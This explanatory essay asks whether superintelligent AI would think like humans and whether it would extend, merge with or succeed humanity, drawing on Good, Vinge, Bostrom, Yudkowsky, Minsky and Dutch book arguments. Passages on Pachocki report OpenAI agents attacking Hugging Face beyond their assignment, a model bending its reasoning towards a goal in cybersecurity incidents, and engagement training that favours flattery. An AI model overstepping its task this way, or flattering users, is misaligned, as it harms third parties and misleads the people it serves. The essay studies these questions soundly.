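# Whether superintelligent AI would reason as humans do, and whether it would continue human evolution

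## What the two questions ask

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. None exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and their progress has renewed interest in two older questions. The first is whether such a mind would still think as we do, using the concepts people use and drawing inferences by rules people also use. The second is whether AI continues human evolution, by extending human thinking or by taking over from humanity, or is something separate.

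### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Good thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. He expected people to build the first one in their own image, out of vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought a theory of the human brain would partly explain its behaviour. Machines would design the later ones, and he declined to predict how: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

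Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and drew a darker conclusion from it, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He used the name "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and our existing models of the future stop working, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished two ways of surpassing people. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed. As an example, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years of its own time would produce any human insight.

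The definition now in common use, with its test of "virtually all domains of interest", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It doesn't require a machine. An EA Forum entry on the subject includes biological superintelligence, which might come from genetic engineering, and lists speed, collective and quality forms. The speed form corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity and the quality form roughly to his strong superhumanity, while a collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together outperform any person. Bostrom's definition sets only a level of performance, which two systems could reach through entirely different internal processes, so accepting it doesn't settle whether a superintelligent AI would think as humans do.

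### How language models work

Much of the current evidence about machine thinking comes from large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build these models in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run a network with billions of adjustable numbers over an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more likely.

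Post-training then shapes how the model uses this ability. Developers train it on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score may reflect people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solution. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

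The first training stage gives more reason than the second to expect a model to think like a person. Human text is full of human categories, so a network that predicts it well should learn many of them. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check rewards any correct result, even if the model reached it in a way a person wouldn't.

Inside a running model, text becomes long lists of numbers, which each layer of the network transforms and passes to the next. A representation is a pattern of activity inside a brain or network that tracks something and affects what the system does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) requires that the pattern systematically track some regularity across a range of contexts and play a reproducible part in the model's computation or output. Most arbitrary boundaries drawn through the possible lists of numbers don't qualify,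 because they correspond to nothing the model uses. A direction in a model's activity that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusing requests does qualify. The model refused far less often when they removed this direction and more often when they added it.

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write at length before they reply, and OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* places these models at the core of the last two years' gains in capability. The network outputs the text a word or so at a time. Its representations are in the activity that produces the text, so the text is not a direct view of the machine's thinking. Only experiments can show how closely the written steps match the underlying computation.

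In late 2026 these systems do some work faster than any person could but fall short at other work that people do routinely. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, says its Fable 5.2 model ran more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. But Newsroom America reports that when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. None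 of these systems is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

### Dimensions and rules

People use the word "dimension" for two things when they talk about machine minds. It can mean an axis of ability, such as arithmetic, planning or recognising objects. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence has many such axes and that every way of reducing them to one number is arbitrary. One formula for weighting the tasks might give a system a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give it a very different score. Human abilities are also uneven. We find language easy and abstract logic hard, and our working memory is very small compared with a computer's.

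This argument weakens the idea of superintelligence less than it may seem to. A system that is ahead of people on every axis comes out ahead under any set of positive weights, so nobody has to agree on the weights. The choice of weights matters for a system that is ahead on some axes and behind on others, as today's models are. People can also still dispute which domains are "of interest".

"Dimension" can also mean a feature along which a mind compares things, such as size, danger or being alive. These conceptual dimensions are the kind that matters for whether a machine would sort the world as we do. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, whose work Pierucci and colleagues draw on, treats concepts as regions in a space with such dimensions. The concept of an apple, for instance, would cover a certain range of sizes, colours, shapes and tastes. A mind could differ from ours by having other dimensions,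 or by having the same ones with different borders between concepts. Language models can be described similarly. Word2Vec, an early system that turned each word into a list of numbers, could represent a relation between words as a step in a numerical space, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen".

A rule of reasoning is a pattern by which a mind passes from some beliefs to others. Some rules are norms, that is, standards for reasoning correctly. Logic allows the step from "if it rained, the road is wet" and "it rained" to "the road is wet". Probability theory requires that two things together are never more likely than one of them alone:

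P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Other rules are habits, and these can break the norms. Someone who thinks flying is more dangerous than driving because plane crashes come easily to mind is relying on a heuristic, a shortcut that often works but sometimes misleads. "Reasoning as humans do" could therefore mean meeting the standards people accept or using the shortcuts people take, and a machine might do one without the other.

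Two reasoners can also share all their norms and still reach different conclusions because their concepts differ. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of Russian, which requires its speakers to choose between *goluboy* (lighter blue) and *siniy* (darker blue), where English has the broader word "blue". Suppose a button falls off a navy coat in a tailor's shop. A Russian-speaking assistant writes down that the missing button is *siniy*, and an English-speaking assistant writes down that it is blue. When a pale blue button turns up on the floor, the Russian speaker concludes that it is the wrong one because it is *goluboy*. The English speaker, working only from the note, cannot rule it out, even though both have applied the same logic correctly.

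The gap in this example is easy to close, because English speakers can see both shades and can write "dark blue." Pierucci and colleagues point out that having a word for a distinction is separate from having a representation of it. With a very different kind of mind, the representation itself might be missing.

### Four ways an AI could be alien

Writers who call AI "alien" do not all mean the same thing, and Pierucci and colleagues distinguish four possibilities.

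An AI could have an alien profile of abilities. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI uses the phrase "alien mind" largely in this sense, for systems that surpass people in some respects and remain different in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call much the same thing "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. The abilities themselves stay recognisable. People know what it is to win a game of chess, for example, even though they cannot play at a superhuman level.

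A superintelligent AI's goals could be alien. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose aims and dispositions people can roughly describe in ordinary psychological terms. They contrast this with the "Shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On that view, the underlying network is itself an agent that only plays the part of the Assistant, and its goals might be inscrutable. However, a dangerous goal that conflicts with human intentions could still be easy to understand, such as the familiar one of gaining power at people's expense.

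An AI could also produce ideas that people can understand but would have been unlikely to think of themselves. Artiles and colleagues describe an "alien space of science", research directions that are scientifically coherent but that existing research communities would probably not propose. Once someone has stated such an idea, scientists can test and build on it like any other.

Finally, an AI could have alien concepts, which are distinctions that it represents and uses but that have no adequate human counterpart. Researchers might locate the relevant pattern, measure when it is active and show that altering it changes the model's output, yet still be unable to say what it stands for. Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may contain such concepts, but treat this as a question for experiment. People may lack a concept only temporarily, as everyone once lacked the concept of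 a gene, or human brains may be unable to form it at all, in which case teaching and research would never close the gap.

An AI could be alien in one of these ways but not the others. A human mind running a million times faster would have superhuman abilities but no alien concepts. An electronic nose is a modest device that detects chemicals with an array of gas sensors, but a network trained on its readings may sort smells into categories that people don't naturally use. High scores on ability tests therefore cannot show whether a machine thinks as people do.

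### Three senses of "continuation"

An AI inherits no genes, so calling it a continuation of human evolution means using "evolution" in a wider sense than biologists usually do. People who call it that may mean humans extended by AI, merged with AI, or succeeded by AI, and all three ideas appear in Vinge's essay.

Extension, or augmentation, means using a tool or implant to increase what a person can think or do while the person remains in charge. Vinge called this "intelligence amplification". In 1993, he thought someone with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He also thought amplification was an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building a machine from scratch, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

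In a merger, person and machine become parts of a single thinker. Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence include interfaces so intimate that their users could reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent, and large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users. Whether a case is a merger or an extension depends on whether a person still directs the work and uses the machine as a tool. The border is blurred, and a brain implant could fall on either side.

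Succession means that AI replaces humans as the leading intelligence. Vinge predicted that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, and he counted physical extinction among the possible outcomes. Some people see succession as a kind of inheritance, with machines carrying on what humanity began, and others see it as plain loss. Vinge drew an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would be a further step of the same sort. However, this sequence of ever faster problem-solvers could continue without its earlier members having any share in what comes later.

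Someone may also reject all three descriptions and hold that AI is separate from humanity, made by humans but continuing nothing about them. How plausible that is depends partly on whether AI would think as humans do. A person can remain in charge of a tool only if they can follow, at least in outline, what it contributes. They could do this if its ideas were ones people can grasp once they see them, but not if it used concepts people could never form. A merger might avoid this problem by changing what the human partner can represent. As for succession, a machine that shared our concepts and standards of reasoning would have a better claim to be humanity's heir than one that shared neither.

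## The case that superintelligence would not think as humans do

The main argument that a superintelligent AI would think unlike people starts from the range of ways a mind could work. Human minds cover only a small part of that range, because one evolutionary history produced them all. Engineers produce AI by a different process, so people have no grounds to assume that its thinking will fall within the human part. That is not itself a reason to expect alien thinking, though writers often treat it as one.

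### The space of possible minds

The British philosopher Aaron Sloman gave the idea its name in a 1984 paper, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". The space consists of all the ways of building a mind. It includes animals, extraterrestrial minds, forms of life that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build, as Murray Shanahan explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018). According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman thought the space had many discontinuities rather than a smooth range from simple minds to complex ones. He wanted researchers to study similarities and differences between systems instead of dividing the world into minds and non-minds.

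Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, tries to specify the size of the space of possible minds. He treats every mind as a program because, he argues, an accurate software simulation of a brain would itself be a mind. A program is a string of ones and zeros, and any such string also represents a whole number, so each mind has its own number. To show that there are infinitely many minds, he imagines one whose favourite number is N. Changing the favourite number to N + 1 gives a new mind, and this step can be repeated forever. The roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived are a finite group within this infinite set.

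This proof gives less support than it seems to, because the argument depends on variety in how minds work. All the minds in the series are identical except for one trivial preference, so there could be infinitely many minds that all think the same way.

Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues that if building a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no design choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. A claim that every possible mind has some property then has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has the property has as many chances to be true. It would therefore be rash to say that every possible mind must have, for example, boredom or a sense of self.

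Arbital accepts that most minds might still have a property in common. Even a large number of designs could all share a property for the same reason. Countless bridges are possible, for example, but all of them have to carry their own weight. Logic and probability might constrain minds in a similar way.

### Why human minds are alike

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, explained why humans should cluster so tightly in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) asks the reader to imagine a biological adaptation that needs ten genes, each of which half the population carries. If the genes are independent, the share of individuals with the full set is

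(1/2)^10 = 1/1024

An adaptation that works in very few individuals can hardly spread. A gene that is useful only alongside other genes has an advantage only where those others are already common. Complex adaptations therefore end up in nearly every member of a sexually reproducing species, and individuals differ mostly in details. Robins all have wings, for example, though some have smoother feathers than others.

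Yudkowsky applies this to the brain. He cites research that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise and show them with the same facial expressions, though psychologists have since disputed how universal the expressions are. He then describes a map of possible minds on which a tiny circle contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest of the map contains all other minds.

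He also wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. People and petunias at least share molecular parts such as ATP synthase, an enzyme that has hardly changed in two billion years. When Yudkowsky repeated the comparison in a post called *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a reader named Phil Goetz objected that this enzyme is only a building block. Every English document uses the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a play in another language. Goetz still agreed that the space of possible minds is very large. By the same reasoning, different parts, such as silicon chips in place of neurons, don't by themselves make two minds think differently.

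Yudkowsky argues that people expect AI to be human-like because humans evolved to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works well when both have the same kind of brain. The habit persists even when people know better. In a 1996 experiment he cites, Barrett and Keil gave people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When the participants retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still tended to treat Uncomp as if it had human limits. This shows how someone could come to expect a human-like AI without good evidence, but not that the expectation is wrong.

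*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI will be cold and logical inside because machines are hard and unfeeling on the outside. *The Matrix* combines both mistakes by having its machines regard human emotion with disgust, which is itself a human emotion. An AI that differed from us might not resemble the robots of science fiction either.

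### A different process

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares the pressures on animals and on language models in *The space of minds*, a short post from 2025. He points out that animals have to keep a body alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection gave them fear and anger, along with drives for status and reproduction. Social animals also devote a great deal of brainpower to telling friends from enemies.

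Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then encourages them to guess what task they face and how to collect the reward for it. Companies also test versions of a model on large numbers of users and keep the ones that bring people back, which favours flattery. Karpathy considers these pressures more important than the differences in hardware and learning method, because they determine what the systems eventually become. He thinks they also explain why models' abilities are so uneven. Evolution pushes animals towards all-round competence because an animal that fails at a vital task dies, but a model faces no comparable penalty for miscounting the letters in "strawberry".

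Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but says the contact is confusing because the models have absorbed so much that humans made. Developers first train a model to imitate people, then build everything else on that base. One of his examples also shows that an unfamiliar pressure can produce a familiar trait. Language models have no ancestors that needed allies, yet training on user ratings can make them flatter people, as humans do.

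In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that nobody can assume an AI follows human principles by default, or extends them as a person would to situations that did not come up in training, because the process that produces AI is fundamentally different from the one that produced human intelligence. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, and the results sometimes surprise them.

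Pachocki cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against "social engineering", which means manipulating people to get into a system. But they took other actions that were outside their assignment and against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. The agents had apparently learned something narrower than the single principle a person might have seen behind all these limits. This is only one case, though, and people also follow some rules while breaking others.

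Pachocki calls machine intelligence "not directly comparable" to ours because its abilities are uneven, which makes it increasingly hard to say how capable it is. Despite the essay's title, he doesn't claim that AI has concepts humans could never form or that it follows a different logic. He writes that the models work through abstract concepts and can simulate facets of human behaviour. He compares studying them to neuroscience, in which researchers find small mechanisms but cannot fully describe the whole. That comparison makes the models sound less alien, since it likens them to human brains. OpenAI also monitors its models largely by reading their chains of thought, which would be of little use if the reasoning were unintelligible. However, Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable.

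### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us and strange to the degree that it doesn't. It can be familiar outwardly, by behaving as we do on tasks that take intelligence, or inwardly, by using the same underlying mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures only outward familiarity, so a chatbot could pass it while using mechanisms unlike ours.

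Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with image classifiers, programs that label the contents of pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change and yet cause a classifier to mislabel it. Some critics took this as proof that the classifiers had never learned what the objects were, but experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggested that the classifiers were responding consistently to patterns in the images that are real but invisible to people. On this reading, a network can rely partly on different features than a person does and still give the same labels except in unusual cases. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the classifiers' errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack intelligence.

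Chilson and Schwitzgebel also call AI the strangest intelligence we have yet encountered. They consider dogs more familiar to us than octopuses, but even an octopus has to find food, find a mate and move a body through the world, and AI has no such needs. Their ranking seems doubtful for language models, which have trained on a large part of what people have written. Whether a language model is stranger than an octopus depends on whether one is asking about drives and bodies or about concepts and arguments.

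### Is there a scale to be above us on?

If minds differ in kind, it is less clear what it means for one to be more intelligent than another. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium. He says intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, as loudness can, though people tend to picture it that way, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius further up and a superintelligence far above them. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order on such a scale. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but are dim in other ways. Kelly sees intelligence as a combination of many kinds of thinking, and he expects AI to add new kinds. Aeroplanes fly with fixed wings and propellers, which no animal uses, and he thinks machines will likewise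 invent ways of thinking not found in nature. He considers this the main benefit of AI, because some hard problems may need a kind of thought that people lack.

Kelly also denies that any single machine will do everything better than people do. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs and cannot optimise every dimension at once. After two centuries of industrial progress, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly expect systems with superhuman strengths and some lasting weaknesses, which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant systems". They think these are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task.

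The trade-off argument is weaker than it looks. A trade-off limits what a designer can do with fixed resources, but AI developers aren't limited to those of a human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal. A generalist machine might be worse than a specialist machine at every task and still be better than any person at all of them. Developers can also combine many specialists into one system. Whether they will succeed in every domain depends on engineering, not on the number of dimensions.

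Even so, people who stress how different AI could be often also rely on a single scale. Yudkowsky writes that the range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. This picture places minds along a line, whereas his map of possible minds doesn't rank them. The two are compatible if the line measures what a mind can achieve and the map shows how it works. But then a claim that a system is a thousand times smarter is no reason to think it is more alien. Pachocki's warning depends on neither picture. He says an AI could be very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human capabilities, even if it doesn't surpass them all.

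### Ideas beyond human reach

A mind could be strange and still open to study, as an octopus's mind is. Some philosophers think humans cannot understand certain things, however long they study them. A mind is cognitively closed to something if its make-up prevents it from forming the concepts needed to understand that thing.

Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" contains a well-known argument for such limits. Bats find their way by echolocation, and nothing in human experience is similar enough for us to imagine how it feels. A scientist could know everything about a bat's brain and still not know this. Nagel concluded that there may be facts humans could never have the concepts to understand. He added that our lacking the concepts is no evidence against such facts. Infinite numbers, for example, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before the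 mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them.

Nagel's main example concerns experience, however, which a superintelligence might not have. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued more generally that any mind has a built-in structure that makes some thoughts possible and is likely to put others out of reach. We readily accept that spiders have such limits, and Fodor saw no reason to think humans are different.

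Colin McGinn gave closure its standard definition in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property. Something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and something closed to a monkey may be open to us. McGinn argued that humans are closed to whatever it is about the brain that explains consciousness, because we find experiences by introspection and tissue by examining the brain, but cannot find the link between them by either method.

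The gap between monkeys and humans may be a poor analogy for the gap between humans and a superintelligence. Conitzer uses a similar analogy with ants in *Ant-Aligned Humans* to question whether our concepts could guide such a system at all. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a farewell post to an online forum where many of these arguments developed, rejects the comparison with chimpanzees because humans can reason abstractly with mathematical models. The post describes this ability as fully general in principle and says that no part of nature has stayed beyond human understanding once there was enough evidence. The physicist David Deutsch also denies that there is a limit to what people can understand. On this view, humans have already crossed the only major threshold.

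Humans do have resources that no other animal has. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once but can use pen and paper to work through a proof hundreds of pages long. A monkey presumably doesn't know that quantum theory exists, but people can refer to things they don't understand, as McGinn does when he writes about the unknown property behind consciousness.

The record of science is weaker evidence than the farewell post suggests, though. If there are questions that humans cannot formulate, they won't appear on any list of unsolved problems, so we can't infer how many we have missed from our success with the questions we can ask. A person can also check every line of a proof without grasping the idea behind it. Nobody has shown that any particular idea is beyond human understanding, or ruled out that some are.

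Yampolskiy claims to prove that no human could ever fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. This holds only if understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of its states, and people don't understand things that way. A child who has learned long addition understands a procedure that works for infinitely many pairs of numbers, without storing the answers. A vast mind might be easier to understand than a small one if it were more simply organised.

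Even if humans can't grasp some ideas, a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be able to grasp them either. Its own structure would probably limit what it could think, and some of those limits might be the same as ours.

### From possible minds to the ones people build

The weakest step in the argument is inferring what actual minds will be like from what most possible minds are like. Most possible minds may be alien, but developers don't pick minds at random. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by the pseudonymous writer segyges, discusses a similar puzzle about the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which prove that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. The theorems seem to imply that no optimisation method is worth having. Some methods work very well in practice because the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems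 and tend to resemble one another.

The same reasoning applies to minds. The chance that a new AI thinks like a human is

P(human-like) = the sum, over all human-like designs, of P(the development process produces that design)

The chance that a process produces a human-like AI equals the human-like share of all possible designs only if the process is equally likely to produce any of them. A process that strongly favours human-like designs could produce one nearly every time, even if there were 2^1,000,000,000 alternatives. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter named Maelin made the related point that the AIs people could soon invent are only a subset of the possible ones. Maelin could think of no compelling argument about whether that subset overlaps much or little with the minds that evolution produces.

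Training on human text now gives a reason to expect AI to think somewhat as humans do, since a network predicts that text better if it picks up human categories and patterns of inference. The network also acquires much of what people learn from one another, such as algebra and the rules of evidence, which it can get from books as a student does. The circles on Yudkowsky's map represent biological descent, but a language model that is far from us in descent could be much closer in what it has learned.

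This doesn't prove that language models think like people, because a system can predict something without resembling it, as weather models do with storms. A network might reach human conclusions by a different method, and researchers have to measure its internal representations to find out. Still, training on human text makes human-like concepts much more likely than the size of the space of possible minds would suggest.

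The usual reply is that training doesn't end with human text. Pachocki describes a safety method that draws on the "aligned", or well-behaved, part of what models learned in pre-training, but he says it may not survive further optimisation. If developers train a generally aligned model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its thoughts to reach the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. Rewarding results alone could move a system away from human ways of thinking in the same way.

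Pachocki's example is of motivated reasoning, in which someone starts from the conclusion they want and finds arguments to fit. This is a common human failing, and the model may well have learned it from us. A system can depart from well-behaved human thinking and still think as humans do, so the example doesn't show that reward has taken the model beyond human thinking altogether. To show that, researchers would need to find concepts or steps of reasoning in the model that human text could not have supplied.

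The reply is stronger for future systems. The more of a system's training consists of pursuing rewards, the less its initial training on human text may matter, and a system that learned entirely by trial and error would have no such initial training. Pachocki also expects AI to take over more of its own development in the next few years. If machines design their successors, as Good imagined, the influence of human text could fade with each generation, unless later machines need the same concepts for other reasons.

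## The case that any capable mind would share our basic rules

Training on human text is one reason to expect human-like concepts in a machine. Some philosophers and scientists propose another, arguing that any capable mind would need certain concepts and rules, whatever process produced it. If they are right, even a superintelligence that had never read human text would count, plan and weigh evidence in ways people could recognise.

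### Scarce resources and simple ideas

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argues that people could talk with intelligent aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both sides would think in similar ways. His arguments, which he admits are "very weak", rest on two principles.

The first, which he calls economics, starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. To manage them, Minsky argues, any intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. He illustrates the need for objects with a scene that has 50 features. The number of possible combinations of features is about a quadrillion:

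2^50 ≈ 1,000,000,000,000,000

A creature that treated each combination of features as a separate situation would never meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. If it groups features into things that stay much the same from one scene to the next, it can apply what it has already learned about them. Causes matter because a mind has to know which features help predict the results of its actions. Goals let it measure progress and break a hard problem into easier ones. Minsky could not prove that every intelligence must solve problems this way, but he knew of no other method as powerful.

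Minsky's second principle, sparseness, is his claim that when simple processes produce two similar things, the two are usually identical. Some ideas therefore have no simple variants, because anything similar but not identical to them is far more complicated. His main example is arithmetic.

Minsky based this partly on an experiment with Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols according to a finite set of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow began listing all possible machines and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky concluded that machines that count in a similar but not identical way must be much more complicated. A mind that tries simple ideas first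 would find ordinary counting long before it found an alternative.

As a schoolboy, he had run into the same rigidity when he tried to invent an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus. Every version either gave wrong answers or turned out to have no signs at all. Small changes to the numbers also fail. For example, if 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would have to equal 0 and 4 + 5 would equal 3.

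Minsky's explanation is that there are far fewer small sets of rules than possible results. Ten binary digits can encode only 1,024 different recipes, which can produce at most 1,024 results, but there are 2^1000 possible patterns of a thousand digits. Almost none of those patterns has a ten-digit recipe. If a pattern does have one, a slightly changed version will probably need a much longer recipe.

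Minsky goes too far when he calls arithmetic in which 6 equals 0 useless for keeping track of real things. Clocks work in a similar way, since three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock. Still, anyone who can use a clock can count, so an alien that used such a system could probably learn ours. Minsky's sample of a few thousand very small machines is also narrow. Stephen Wolfram points out in *Showing Off to the Universe* that simple rules can produce elaborate patterns, as in cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. Simple processes are evidently more varied than Minsky's sample suggests, but his principle could still hold if few of them do the same job as counting.

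Minsky himself raises a more serious objection through an imaginary critic, who asks about aliens that have evolved far beyond us. He concedes that his arguments may hold only for fairly early stages of a mind's development, while it is still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. This is a large concession if the mind is a superintelligence, which could have the resources to explore complicated ideas that a more limited mind would never reach. Minsky replies that even a very advanced mind would have to keep track of the space and time it uses, and that we might communicate with the part of it that does so.

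An argument Minsky doesn't make also supports this reply. Each additional feature in a scene doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 more features multiply it by about a million. A mind with a million times our memory could therefore list the combinations for only about 20 more features than we can, and it would still have to divide the world into things.

However, a capable mind might not divide the world into the same things we do. The economics principle gives any mind a reason to have objects, causes and goals as general categories, but we can't infer from it whether a mind would have the concept of an apple or of danger. Minsky accepts that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated ideas have many alternatives. He also warns that we are bad at judging which of our concepts are simple. For example, standing on two feet feels easy to us but might astonish some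 aliens.

Minsky also assumed that minds develop by trying simple ideas first. This is less obviously true of an AI, because developers train a very large network from the start. If separately trained networks arrive at similar representations, that would be some evidence for a principle like sparseness.

### Beliefs that guarantee a loss

Another argument concerns how strongly a mind should believe things. Philosophers call a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1, a credence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.60 that it will rain tomorrow and also a credence of 0.60 that it won't. Suppose too that the agent will pay 0.60 for any bet that returns 1 if a claim with that credence is true. A bookmaker sells it one bet on rain and one against. The agent pays 1.20 in total, and exactly one of the bets returns 1:

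If it rains: 1 − 0.60 − 0.60 = −0.20

If it doesn't rain: 1 − 0.60 − 0.60 = −0.20

The agent loses 0.20 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The agent avoids one here only if its two credences add up to 1. If each were 0.40 and the agent would sell bets at that price, the bookmaker could buy both for 0.80 and collect 1.

Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, describes such cases as the most famous justification for the view that credences should obey the rules of probability. According to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), the original argument came from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and David Lewis later extended it to learning. Lewis's version says that an agent should plan to revise its credence in a hypothesis H, when it learns some evidence E, by the rule

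new P(H) = P(E if H is true) × P(H) / P(E)

None of this mentions human brains. The argument seems to apply to any agent that acts on uncertain beliefs, including one made of silicon.

Philosophers still disagree about how to make the argument work. Ramsey mentioned the threat of a sure loss only in passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes, and it isn't clear what he meant it to show. An agent might also refuse to bet, and so avoid the loss. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* suggests an answer that doesn't depend on money. Someone who believes it will rain but disbelieves that it will rain or snow is inconsistent. Someone who is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow" seems to make the same kind of mistake, even if they never place a bet.

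A bigger difficulty is that obeying these rules, which philosophers call coherence, doesn't fix an agent's priors, its credences before it sees the evidence. Suppose two agents see a coin land heads three times in a row, and both know that it is either fair or two-headed. Three heads are eight times as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one. An agent that began by giving the two possibilities equal credence should now have a credence of about 0.89 that the coin is two-headed. An agent that began with a credence of one in a thousand should still have a credence below 0.01. Both agents are coherent, but more evidence would bring them closer together, and after 20 heads in a row both should be over 99% confident that the coin is two-headed.

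Evidence does not always have this effect, because agents may generalise with different concepts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund explains that a thing is grue if it is green and observed before some future time *t*, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald people have examined so far is both green and grue. An agent that reasons with "grue" where we would use "green" might expect emeralds first observed after *t* to be blue. Neither this agent nor one that uses "green" is vulnerable to a Dutch book, and until *t* arrives, evidence cannot change the relative odds of their hypotheses, because both predict the same observations.

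Coherence also does not determine an agent's goals. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to spread it can follow the same rules of probability.

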